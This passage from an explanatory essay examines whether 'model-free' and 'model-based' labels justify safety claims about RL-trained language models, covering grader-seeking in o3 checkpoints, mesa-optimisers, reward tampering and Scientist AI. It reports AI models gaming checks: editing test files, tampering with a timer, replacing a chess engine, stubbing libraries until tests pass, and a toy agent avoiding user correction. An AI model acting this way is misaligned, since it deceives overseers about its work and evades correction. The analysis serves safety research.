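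The rise in o3 could have other causes. The late checkpoint mentioned the content of the documents more often in its reasoning, so it might have been better at remembering them. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pairing with the grader. But on each of the ten tasks they added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the comparison uses few, unusual responses. The researchers also considered longer reasoning and the believability of the documents, but neither seemed to explain the rise. They have not yet compared the grader with an authority even closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

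Evidence from inside other networks also suggests that thoughts about graders affect behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. If thoughts about the grader raise reward, reinforcement learning should make them more common, as in the example of the 1% of rollouts.

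### The gap as a revaluation test

Højmark and colleagues' method closely resembles the revaluation test used on rats, though they don't make the comparison themselves. Adams and Dickinson's rats learned, away from the lever, to associate the pellets with illness, and the o3 checkpoints learned what the grader rewards from documents, outside any coding task. Before the test, neither the rats nor the checkpoints had been rewarded for changing their behaviour.

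The late checkpoint changed its behaviour after reading about a grader, so at least some of its choices depend on a stored belief about what earns reward. If it had written loops only because training had reinforced them, we would expect it to keep writing them. In this respect it behaves like the animal that plans, even though it was trained with a policy gradient.

The parallel isn't exact, because the rats learned that a familiar outcome had lost its value, whereas the documents change which action leads to a high score without changing the score's value. The caution about Dyna also applies. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so the documents could have altered its coding habits directly, without the network using a belief when it writes a program. The design makes this less likely, because both copies were trained on documents that mention both styles equally often, and only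 the match between styles and parties differs. Some responses also state the grader's preference before following it, but as with any chain of thought, this can be a justification for a choice already made.

### End or means, and Turner's conditions

A model could follow the grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because it wants to avoid retraining and protect some other goal. The grader gap would be the same in both cases, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't separate them. The difference matters most when no grader is present, because a model that values approval would have nothing definite to aim for, while one with another goal could start pursuing it. The model could also treat the grader's rules as the definition of the task, as a student might write for an examiner without caring about marks in general.

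A reward-seeker is usually described as a model that wants a high reward in the current episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted developers to deploy it would also have reason to please graders.

The study weakens Turner's case as it applies to language models, since it suggests that beliefs about the grader can gain influence during ordinary capability training. But it doesn't satisfy the conditions he set in December 2025. The o3 run probably meets the second condition, which concerns standard training, although outsiders can't inspect it.

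The experiments with documents never gave the model a choice between reward and the task, which the first condition requires. A program works equally well with comprehensions or loops, and breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. The request for an odd number comes closer, because the model got the supposed reward only by failing to do what the user asked. But the researchers selected that transcript as an illustration. Across their tests with hints in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of cases, well below Turner's 70%.

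Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it, but this doesn't meet the third condition because reading a script doesn't change the reward. Redwood's models come closer to meeting it because they learned to pass by editing the test files. Whether that editing counts depends on the same question as the overwritten timer. The editing was also no longer frequent when Højmark and colleagues checked. After the training on documents, the Kimi version edited the test file in 13% of attempts and the gpt-oss version in 2%.

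The same method could test the first condition directly. The documents could describe a faulty grader that passes any file containing a certain comment, even if the program doesn't run, and fails working programs without it. If the comment also stopped the program from running, the model would have to choose between passing the grader and writing a working program.

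## Other safety claims drawn from either label

Besides claims about reward-seeking, people make four reassuring arguments based on how developers train language models. Some infer from the label "model-free" that the system can't come up with a harmful plan it never tried, or that it contains no optimiser of its own. Others infer from "model-based" that developers can inspect or repair the system's predictions and its goals separately. The fourth argument, which needs neither label, is that developers use too little reinforcement learning to change much.

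### Plans that no rollout contained

A policy gradient strengthens only actions that occurred in some rollout and scored well. This seems to imply that the trained system repeats what worked, so it won't carry out a harmful plan that never occurred in training. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post that mostly warns about reinforcement learning, comes close to this conclusion from observation. In a footnote, its author reports that all the untruths they had seen from language models fitted the assumption that the models just want a good reward for the next token, and that they had seen no evidence of lying for longer-term goals.

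The argument works for a lookup table that stores a separate entry for every state, because updating one entry doesn't change the others. But a network uses the same parameters in every state, so training it to persist at one task can make it more persistent at others. A network can also combine familiar steps into new sequences. If an agent can use 20 ordinary commands, such as copying a file or stopping a process, there are $20^5 = 3.2$ million possible five-command sequences, and 100,000 rollouts of that length could include at most about 3% of them. Developers want the agent to generalise to the rest so that it can handle new tasks, but the same ability lets it combine harmless commands into a harmful sequence. It can also learn of harmful plans without trying them, because its pretraining data includes descriptions of frauds and break-ins.

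*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases, up to early 2025, in which models seemed to work out how to cheat instead of discovering it by chance. Researchers at Palisade asked several models to beat a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the program with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a network. After several failed attempts, the model wrote a script that copied the original network and added random noise so that the copy looked fine-tuned.

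Training may have rewarded similar tricks, though. The same post points out that if some training tasks had faulty graders, models could have learned to cheat on those and then cheated elsewhere. OpenAI saw such cheating during a training run, when a model that was supposed to repair code replaced a software library with a stand-in, then did the same to 19 other files until the tests passed. But even if such a habit explains the chess cases, it led to a plan that training on code probably never contained, which shouldn't happen if the argument is right.

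The post also describes METR's tests of o3 before its release, in which o3 tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of task attempts. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. At first, o3 wrote a program that copied the reference solution's output, and labelled this a "cheating route" in a code comment. Later it tampered with the timer so that it could set the recorded time. Because o3 had access to the scoring code, it could have worked out both tricks during the task. But the training recipes aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether training had already rewarded something similar.

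A safety assessment should check whether the system can devise a harmful plan it has never tried, and whether it does so when the plan would help. Developers have the training records, so they could set a task whose only harmful shortcut appears in none of them and see whether the system finds it. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that a more capable successor wouldn't.

### Optimisers that training produces

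An agent might find such a shortcut by searching for it internally. According to the second argument, model-free training won't produce a network that searches this way, because the training algorithm never searches through plans. One participant in an online debate similarly argued that model-free methods produce learned rules of thumb that happen to score well. He thought most of the danger came from systems like AlphaGo, which contain a component that directly maximises reward.

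*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains what the argument leaves out. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing good results doesn't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but only its designer did any searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters. If it finds parameters that make the network search too, the network is a mesa-optimiser.

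Policy-gradient training doesn't prevent a network from learning to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of DQN, the model-free method that learned Atari games. They argue that if developers could train an ordinary DQN system to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A system with built-in search, such as AlphaZero, has less need to learn its own. So if the label "model-free" is informative here, it may mean that training on a hard task more strongly favors learning an internal search.

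They also offer a toy model of when this pays. Training has a total amount of optimisation $P$ to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. There are $N$ situations, each of which needs a different strategy. If the network does $x$ bits of searching for itself in every situation, and producing a network that can do so costs training $f(x)$ bits, the total optimisation applied to each situation is

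$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 50x$. If training uses all of $P$ for rules of thumb, each of the $N$ situations gets $1{,}000/N$ bits. If it uses all of $P$ for a network that searches, each situation gets 20 bits. Rules of thumb therefore do better with ten situations, where they give 100 bits each, but search does better with 100 situations, where rules of thumb give only 10. This is because the rules have to cover every situation in advance, while a search can concentrate on the current one.

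Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied situations favour search, and language models face an enormous variety of them. They add that predicting people may require a network to model how people plan, and it could use the same machinery to plan for itself. Being able to save intermediate results also favours search, and a chain of thought makes this possible. However, a forward pass allows limited computation, and gradient descent may never reach a working search if a partial one doesn't improve the score. In 2019 they thought rules of thumb generally had the advantage over search, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. That reason is weaker for models that write thousands of tokens before they answer.

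The Sokoban network shows that model-free training can produce internal planning, although its crude way of evaluating routes makes it a borderline case under this definition. If a language model does search, researchers would still need to know what it searches for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose real objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to do that is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The update rule is the same whether the robot's objective is dust or clean floors, so researchers would have to look inside the network for the objective that guides its search, or test the robot in situations where collecting dust doesn't clean the floor.

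One remedy they consider is to build the search in by hand and train a separate component to predict the reward. This avoids part of the problem, although the component may still predict badly in unfamiliar situations. The third argument is about this kind of design.

### Predictions and goals in separate parts

The robot hand's planner kept its predictions separate from its scoring, so engineers could check or change either one on its own. Someone who calls a fine-tuned language model "model-based" might expect the same benefits from it.

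Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a separation can be valuable. They study agents that could get more reward by interfering with whatever computes the reward. In one example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Two settings, each $+1$ or $-1$, determine the reward for a diamond and for a rock. The user wants only diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks by mistake. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on a particular square, and if it meets the user, the user corrects both settings.

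An ordinary reward-maximising agent predicts its future reward, so it changes both settings to $+1$ and collects everything. The remedy is to predict future states instead and score them with the reward function the agent has now:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $S_i$ is the state predicted for step $i$, and $\theta_t$ stands for the current settings. Flipping a setting doesn't directly raise this total, because the formula scores every future state with $\theta_t$.

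An agent of this type can still take into account that new settings would change its later actions. If it does, it protects its current settings, even wrong ones. If it ignores this, it has no reason to avoid the user. With one diamond and two rocks, and room for all of them in the goal area, the final scores are:

| Agent | What it does | Reward per step | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future reward | Sets both to +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
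| Uses current settings, plans for changes to them | Avoids the user, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses current settings, ignores possible changes | Meets the user, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that serves the user best receives the least reward. The second agent has the same two components as the third but does worse for the user than an agent without them, so separation isn't sufficient. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward settings don't directly affect the outside world.

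Both versions of the remedy need a predictor of states and a reward function that a program can apply to states that haven't occurred. An ordinary fine-tuned language model has neither as a separate part. RLHF does produce a separate reward model, which developers can inspect or replace, but the language model doesn't use it when generating text. Replacing the reward model after training doesn't change the language model's behavior until developers do more reinforcement learning, just as the news about the cheese didn't change the behavior of the animal that relied on cached door values.

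Developers can build a separate predictor and scoring rule around a network that lacks them. A harness could sample five possible commands from the network, predict the result of each with a second component, and use a third to score the results and choose a command. Operators could then replace the scoring rule without retraining anything. But these components are outside the network, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal what the network itself predicted or why it generated those five commands.

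Everitt and colleagues discuss a related remedy for false inputs. Suppose a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS show it has arrived, so it stops driving. To prevent this, the reward function could score the car's belief about its location instead of the GPS reading. This works only if the reward function can interpret the belief. One predictor might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function made for one would reward the opposite behaviour with the other. The problem could easily arise in a fine-tuned network, because training that changes its behaviour can also change how it represents its beliefs.

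*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system with separate parts from the start. The system, called Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate possible causal explanations of the data, weighted by probability, and its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those explanations. For example, if an action has no chance of causing harm under one of two equally probable explanations and an 80% chance under the other, the average is 40%. A safeguard that allows at most 10% would therefore block the action, whereas a system that had settled on the first explanation would allow it.

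Bengio and colleagues use the two labels differently from most reinforcement learning researchers. They call every end-to-end training method model-free, including next-token pretraining, because it doesn't form explicit hypotheses. By this standard a language model is model-free even before any reinforcement learning, whereas Yang and colleagues suggested that the same pretraining might build a world model. These views are compatible because a network can learn a lot about the world without storing it separately from the procedure that answers questions. Without explicit hypotheses, a network trained on text learns how likely people are to write a statement. Their proposed Scientist AI would represent the truth of the statement separately, as one possible cause of somebody's writing it.

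The proposed inference machine would itself be a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues expect many of its quick answers to remain hard to interpret. Researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow fields. Bengio and colleagues also don't assume that a model-based design will stay free of goals. A forecast can influence the event it predicts, and someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. They therefore add other precautions, such as giving the system no memory between questions and having it answer as though its answer will have no effect.

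Researchers can test whether a system has a separate goal and predictor by trying to replace one without changing the other, then checking whether the system's choices change accordingly. Robot hands and other systems with separate components can pass this test. In a fine-tuned network, researchers would first have to find the two parts, which may not exist separately.

### Reinforcement learning as a thin layer

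The last argument is that pretraining determines most of the system's behavior and reinforcement learning changes it only slightly, so the pretraining text remains a good guide to how the system behaves. This argument has some merit. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that you can plausibly guess how a pretrained network will continue an ordinary web page, whereas nobody can say much in advance about AlphaZero's move in a complicated position. The same commenter expected new safety problems if reinforcement learning came to play a much larger part in language models.

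This was part of a discussion that Leong (2024) started with *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* Leong was asking about systems of equal capability, which is harder to answer than whether a less capable system is safer. Several people replied that the amount of reinforcement learning was the wrong thing to measure. One reason is that ordinary pretraining can itself be written as reinforcement learning. Suppose the network guesses the next token and receives a reward of $1/\pi(x)$ if it guesses the actual token $x$, and nothing otherwise. It guesses $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, so if the training code treats the reward as a fixed number, the average policy-gradient update is

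$$\pi(x) \cdot \frac{1}{\pi(x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(x) = \nabla \log \pi(x)$$

This is exactly the pretraining update. A network trained this way would behave just like a pretrained one, even though all its training was reinforcement learning. The important difference between kinds of reinforcement learning is how many different outputs can earn a reward. Here only one token earns a reward at each step, while a test suite rewards any program that passes, including one that cheats.

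Another reply gave an example in the opposite direction, in which developers could train a policy by reinforcement learning and then train a second network to imitate it. The second network would have had no reinforcement learning, but it's not clear why it would be any safer. Others pointed out that without reinforcement learning, developers might need a more knowledgeable network to get the same usefulness. Leong also worried that any method for reaching a given capability without reinforcement learning would produce something still more capable once somebody added reinforcement learning.

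A similar exchange followed *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. One commenter accepted that reinforcement learning makes language models more capable and more like agents. He still thought it worthwhile because it encourages developers to build systems that reason in text, which he considered easier to align. His argument depends on the written reasoning being a reasonably complete account of the system's decisions, and the experiments with hints give reason to doubt that it is. In another reply, a commenter objected to comparing systems at equal capability, because the first priority should be to keep capability below a dangerous level.

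Fine-tuning that changes a network's behaviour very little on average can still matter a lot for safety. Suppose it affects only one prompt in 10,000, and on that prompt it raises the probability of a harmful command from 0.1% to 100%. The KL divergence from the pretrained network is $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$ on that prompt, but only about 0.0007 averaged over all prompts, which would look like almost no change. Predictions of the system's behaviour based on the pretraining text would be very accurate on average but completely wrong on the prompt that triggers the harmful command.

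Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training since 2024. The first reasoning models used very little compute for it compared with pretraining, but they learned to make good use of much longer chains of thought (about 30 times longer in one case). This improved them more than better reasoning at the same length did. Developers have since put more emphasis on large-scale reinforcement learning, although they rarely publish its share of total compute. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that nearly all of its examples come from models with extensive reinforcement learning. Those models were also more capable, so the examples can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of capability. The post suggests comparing reasoning models with the models they started from, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The grader gap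 increased during o3's training, which is some evidence that behaviour can change substantially within a single run.

Behaviour that is predictable from the pretraining text isn't necessarily safe, either. Bengio and colleagues say that a pretrained network has no goals of its own, but that a prompt can give it one and make it act as a person with that goal would. The pretraining text includes many examples of people lying to get what they want, so a network prompted this way may lie too.

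### What each claim would need

| Claim | Property it needs | What the label tells us | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, so it won't devise an untried harmful plan | The network can't, or won't, combine what it knows into a new harmful plan | Training used sampled outcomes, which says nothing about how the network generalises | Set tasks whose only harmful shortcut appears in no training rollout |
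| Model-free, so it contains no learned optimiser | No internal search guided by an objective | The training algorithm has no search over plans, which may increase the need for one in the network | Look for internal alternatives and evaluations, change them, and see whether the choice changes |
| Model-based, so we can inspect or fix predictions and goals separately | A predictor and a goal that someone can replace one at a time | A system designed this way has a separate predictor, but a fine-tuned network need not | Replace one part without retraining and check that behaviour changes as expected |
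| Reinforcement learning is a thin layer, so pretraining text predicts behaviour | Fine-tuned behaviour stays close to pretrained behaviour, even on rare and dangerous prompts | Neither label says how much training changed | Compare copies of one network after different amounts of reinforcement learning, including on rare, high-stakes prompts |
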